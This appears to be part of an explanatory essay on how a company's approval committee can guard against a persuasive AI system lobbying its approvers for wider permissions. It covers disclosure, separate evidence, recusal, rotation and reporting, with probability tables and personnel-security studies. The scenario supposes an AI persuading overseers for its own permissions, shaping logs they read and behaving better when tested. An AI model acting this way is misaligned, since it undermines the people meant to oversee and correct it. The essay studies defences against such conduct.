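Labels on AI-written text reduce its persuasive effect by a point or two at most, so a note saying "prepared with AI assistance" will do little to make Ben more sceptical. Disclosure is more useful for keeping Chiara from counting Amara's and Ben's views as separate analyses when both are repeating the system's. To avoid that mistake, she needs to know which of Amara's claims came from the system and what Amara did to check each one.

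A useful disclosure would therefore address each claim separately. Amara might write that the system told her the old tests used an outdated configuration, that she confirmed this in the test files, and that she accepted its estimate of the error rate without checking it. She should write this down right away, before she forgets which ideas came from the system.

The company can check Amara's account if it keeps the system's side of the conversations and links it to the decision, as *Awareness Training Won't Protect Employees from Their Own AI Tools* recommends. But giving Ben and Chiara the full transcripts would expose two more approvers to the same persuasion, because the transcripts contain weeks of the system's best arguments and its answers to every objection Amara raised. Someone without a vote could read them instead and report only which claims came from the system and which of those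 anyone had checked.

Disclosure fails most easily when people are embarrassed to disclose. If colleagues treat every mention of the system as an admission of wrongdoing, Amara will mention it less. Disclosure can also backfire if Ben takes a long, candid list of sources as proof that somebody has done the checking.

### Evidence the AI did not supply

Ben and Chiara could each gather some evidence themselves, without using the system or reading Amara's case first. This does more than the other measures to restore the independence the company wanted from three approvers, because an error in what the system told Amara would no longer affect what the other two find.

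Both the benefit and the drawback appear in the version of the voting-in-turn example where the system has won Amara over regardless of the evidence. The table compares that version's result, in which Chiara follows the earlier votes, with the result if Ben and Chiara each vote only on their own review.

| How Ben and Chiara vote | Accuracy of each review | Unsafe proposals approved | Safe proposals approved |
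| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chiara follows the earlier votes | 2 in 3 | 33% | 67% |
| Each uses only their own review | 2 in 3 | 11% | 44% |
| Each uses only their own review | 9 in 10 | 1% | 81% |

When reviews are weak, having approvers judge separately blocks more bad proposals, but it also blocks more than half of the good ones. Better reviews largely solve this problem, so spending money on Chiara's tests may help more than adding another rule about meetings.

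Reviewers who work separately can still depend on the same source. The system may have written the logs that Ben reads, or it may behave better in Chiara's tests than it would in use. Ben and Chiara might also ask the same system, or another copy of the same model, to summarise the evidence. *Awareness Training Won't Protect Employees from Their Own AI Tools* cites a large survey in which 66% of respondents said they relied on AI output without checking its accuracy. A company that wants separate evidence has to specify which tools reviewers may use, as well as whom they may talk to.

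### Standing aside

The proposer in the LessWrong exchange wanted to relieve of duty anyone who showed signs of being persuaded. That makes sense for a guard whose only job is to keep a door shut, but an approver's job includes saying yes when the evidence supports it. If committee members had to leave as soon as they agreed, the committee could never approve anything.

A narrower rule might apply to someone who has worked with the system every day for months, or who suddenly changes her mind without pointing to evidence from outside it. The rule should treat a sudden change to "no" the same way as a sudden change to "yes", because otherwise approvers will learn that only one kind of doubt is safe to express.

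If Amara leaves the committee and nobody replaces her, a unanimity rule requires only two consents instead of three, so her departure could make approval easier. She can also keep persuading Ben from outside. The company would do better to give her vote to someone else but still call her as a witness. The others could then question the person who knows the system best, and everyone would understand that she is arguing for one side.

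Experience with conflicts of interest suggests some caution about excluding people. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* found that FDA committee members with financial ties to drug companies were slightly more likely to vote for approval on the FDA's own narrow measure of such ties, but less likely on a broader measure. Members' characteristics, such as their level of expertise, were more clearly related to their votes. The Searle Civil Justice Institute, which set up a task force on these committees, notes that some people inside and outside the FDA worry that strict exclusion rules could make the agency's decisions worse. Months of conversation with a persuasive AI system may well influence people more than a consulting fee does, but nobody has measured that.

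### Rotation

Replacing approvers regularly limits how long the system has to persuade any one of them. It also gives the system new people to talk to, any of whom could be the first it persuades. Which effect is larger depends on how persuasion builds up over time.

Suppose the company either keeps one person in Amara's seat for a year or puts four people in it for three months each. There are at least three ways this could go:

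- If some people are simply easy to persuade, and one in ten gives way within weeks, the single approver has a 10% chance of becoming a convert. With four approvers, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%.
- If the risk is a steady 2% a month for whoever holds the seat, the chance over the year is about 22% under either arrangement. Rotation then helps only because a convert leaves sooner.
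- If persuasion depends on trust that takes six months to develop, three-month terms prevent it almost entirely.

The persuasion experiments can't distinguish between these cases because they used single conversations or a few short ones. If the first case holds, rotating approvers may not always be the cautious choice. New approvers also know less about the system and its past mistakes, and may rely more on what it tells them about itself.

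Banks use a milder version, requiring staff in sensitive jobs to take two weeks off in a row so that a substitute sees the accounts. That exposes hidden fraud, but Amara has nothing hidden for a substitute to find. Two weeks away from the system also wouldn't be enough to undo its influence, since part of the effect of even one conversation can last a month.

### Reporting an attempt

Every measure so far deals with a single attempt at persuasion. A persuader that fails can come back with a better argument, or start with a different approver, unless someone who resisted it reports the attempt.

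Suppose each attempt to win approval succeeds with probability a. If it fails, somebody reports it with probability r, and the report ends the attempts. Otherwise the persuader tries again with the same chances. Let S be the probability that it eventually succeeds. It can succeed now, or fail without a report and be back where it started, so

S = a + (1 − a)(1 − r)S

Solving for S gives

S = a/(a + r(1 − a))

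The table uses three values of *a* from the earlier model of a three-person committee: 0.1% if nobody follows a persuaded member, 7.5% if colleagues follow half the time, and 22.2% if they follow nine times in ten.

| Chance that a failed attempt is reported (r) | a = 0.1% | a = 7.5% | a = 22.2% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 9% | 89% | 97% |
| 5% | 2% | 62% | 85% |
| 21% | 0.5% | 28% | 58% |
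| 50% | 0.2% | 14% | 36% |

A committee that stops 92.5% of attempts still has a 62% chance of eventually being persuaded if people report only one failed attempt in twenty. If they report half, the chance falls to 14%. When the chance that an attempt succeeds (a) and the share of failed attempts reported (r) are both small, halving a has nearly the same effect as doubling r, and it may be easier to get people to report than to make them harder to persuade.

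The formula assumes that the persuader can keep trying indefinitely. If the company let a refused proposal come back only twice, an *a* of 7.5% would give a 21% chance of approval, even if nobody reported anything. That limit would also stop a good proposal that needed a fourth hearing, and it wouldn't cover conversations between votes.

Figures for r from comparable situations are low. A blog post by the security company DomainTools quotes Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches, in which users reported about 5% of phishing emails, and those with recent training about 21%. If a is 7.5%, raising r from 5% to 21% would reduce the chance of eventual success from 62% to 28%. But a phishing email comes from a stranger and is plainly an attack, so reporting it carries no social risk.

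American staff with security clearances have a duty to report worrying behaviour by colleagues. Wood and Marshall-Mies (2003), in *Improving Supervisor and Coworker Reporting of Information of Security Concern*, found that these staff seldom do. They cite a review of 4,721 periodic reinvestigations at four agencies, in which interviews with coworkers produced relevant information in only 1% to 3% of cases, and interviews with supervisors in 2% to 5%. Most of the people under review may have done nothing worth mentioning, so these figures aren't reporting rates. Former spouses, whom investigators rarely interviewed, provided relevant information in 16% to 29% of cases.

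A 1992 survey of 13,432 federal employees, also described by Wood and Marshall-Mies, comes closer to measuring r because it asked people what they had seen and whether they had reported it. Of those who had seen someone use an official position for personal benefit, 35% reported it. The rate was 53% for theft of federal funds and 78% for bribes or kickbacks, which only 23 people had seen. People report more when the wrong is obvious. Without a specific rule, an approver who brings up a proposal over lunch is doing nothing wrong, so the reporting rate would presumably be far below 35%.

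Dickerhoof, Zimmerman and colleagues (2019), in *Personnel Security Underreporting*, took serious events recorded in other Defense Department databases, such as positive drug tests and criminal investigations, and looked for matching entries in the personnel security system. Between 65% and 99% of the events had none, depending on the type of event and how the researchers matched the records. For positive drug tests, the figure was at least 91%. These figures include cases where managers or security officers knew and didn't pass the information on, as well as cases where colleagues kept quiet. Even if Ben tells his manager about an odd conversation, their company may end up with no record of it.

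The staff whom Wood and Marshall-Mies interviewed gave several reasons for not reporting colleagues. They didn't know exactly what they had to report, and often couldn't see what a colleague's drinking or debts had to do with national security. They feared that reporting would harm the colleague or themselves. In the 1992 survey, two fifths of those who reported waste or wrongdoing said they then faced retaliation or threats of it. Another reason was loyalty. One manager said, "We work as a team and train as a team so we ..."

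They also found innocent explanations. Jerry Whitworth's Navy colleagues saw classified papers in his locker and knew he took such material home, but assumed he was catching up on work. Ben would find Amara's enthusiasm even easier to explain away, because the innocent explanation is mostly true.

A reporting rule for approvers should therefore not require anyone to judge a colleague. ODNI's *Personnel Security*, a page from the office that oversees American intelligence agencies, points staff to a short list of serious behaviours they can recognise with little or no speculation. A similar list for approvers might cover only the system arguing for its own permissions and a colleague arguing for the proposal outside a meeting. Ben would note the date and the main points, as he might log a sales call. If everyone logs every such conversation, Ben can log one without accusing anyone.

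PERSEREC (2019), the Pentagon's personnel security research centre, interviewed experts about reporting by supervisors. They recommended clearer policy, training based on realistic scenarios, and better relations between supervisors and security managers. Some also wanted to hold people accountable for failing to report. *Awareness Training Won't Protect Employees from Their Own AI Tools* similarly argues for teaching staff when to escalate instead of telling them to be suspicious. It also argues for exercises that reward people who report odd behaviour by an AI and don't punish those it fools.

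Even a good reporting rule has a gap that training can't close, because the people whom the system persuades don't think of the conversation as an attempt to persuade them. Only those who resisted will report it. Someone also has to act on the reports, and the attempts won't end if the log goes to a manager who already agrees with Amara. But if every entry stops a proposal, the committee's reviews will take time and always end in refusal.

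### When the convert is right

All of these measures risk keeping approvers from learning from each other. Amara may have changed her mind because she found something out, and a committee corrects its errors when its members change each other's minds. If Ben and Chiara resist her every time, the company loses the benefit of the approvers' combined knowledge, because each of them judges using only what they know themselves.

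Groups often fail because their members tell each other too little. Garold Stasser and William Titus showed this in 1985 with groups of four students who had to choose one of three candidates for student president. When every member had read everything about the candidates, more than 80% of the groups chose the best one. In other groups, the researchers told each member about only some of the best candidate's strengths, so that he looked weaker to each of them. Together the members still had all the information, but fewer than a quarter of these groups chose him. Chan and Markou note in a review of later work that discussion tends to concentrate on what everybody already knows.

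That tendency could help a persuasive AI. If all three approvers have read the system's report, they will probably spend most of the meeting on its points, because those are what they have in common. The failed test that only Chiara has seen may get a minute at the end. A rule of silence would make this worse. It would be more useful to ask each approver to include in the private first record anything the others may not know, and to start the meeting with those items.

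Open discussion also lets approvers criticise each other's reasoning. Ben may know that Amara's explanation of the old tests can't be right because his team changed the configuration a month earlier than she thinks, but he can only say so if she has told him the explanation. Chan and Markou advise sharing information while holding back judgements, which is probably the best compromise available to a committee. Amara should share her evidence with everyone early, and say how she intends to vote only when the others do. She can't hide her opinion completely, since she wrote the proposal.

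When Amara does argue for it, Chiara can check whether the reasons hold up without relying on Amara's word. Chiara has to trust Amara to accept "I've worked with it for months and it's careful," but she can test "The old tests used an outdated configuration" by opening the files and running the tests again. She can also check whether the evidence has a source besides the AI. If the configuration date comes from a record that the system can't edit, the claim no longer depends on the system, even though the system pointed it out first. A claim that passes this kind of check deserves the same weight as if Ben had made it.

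Chiara can't check everything this way, because a single conversation with a persuasive AI can contain dozens of checkable claims and Amara has had weeks of such conversations. Chiara will have to ask Amara which three or four claims the decision depends on, and test those. If Amara can't name them, Chiara has a reason to wait.

There are some things Chiara can't check. Even if every claim in the file is true, the selection might be misleading, because nothing in the file shows what the system left out. She also can't observe whether a bad case would have convinced Amara equally well. Nor can she rely on her own feeling of being persuaded, as the persuasion experiments showed. Checking the system's past behaviour doesn't settle how it will behave once it has the permissions.

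A second private vote after the discussion would at least show who had changed their mind. If Ben votes no the first time and yes the second, he can write down why. "Amara explained it well" and "I reran the tests" are both honest answers, but only the rerun tests give Chiara a reason to change her vote too.
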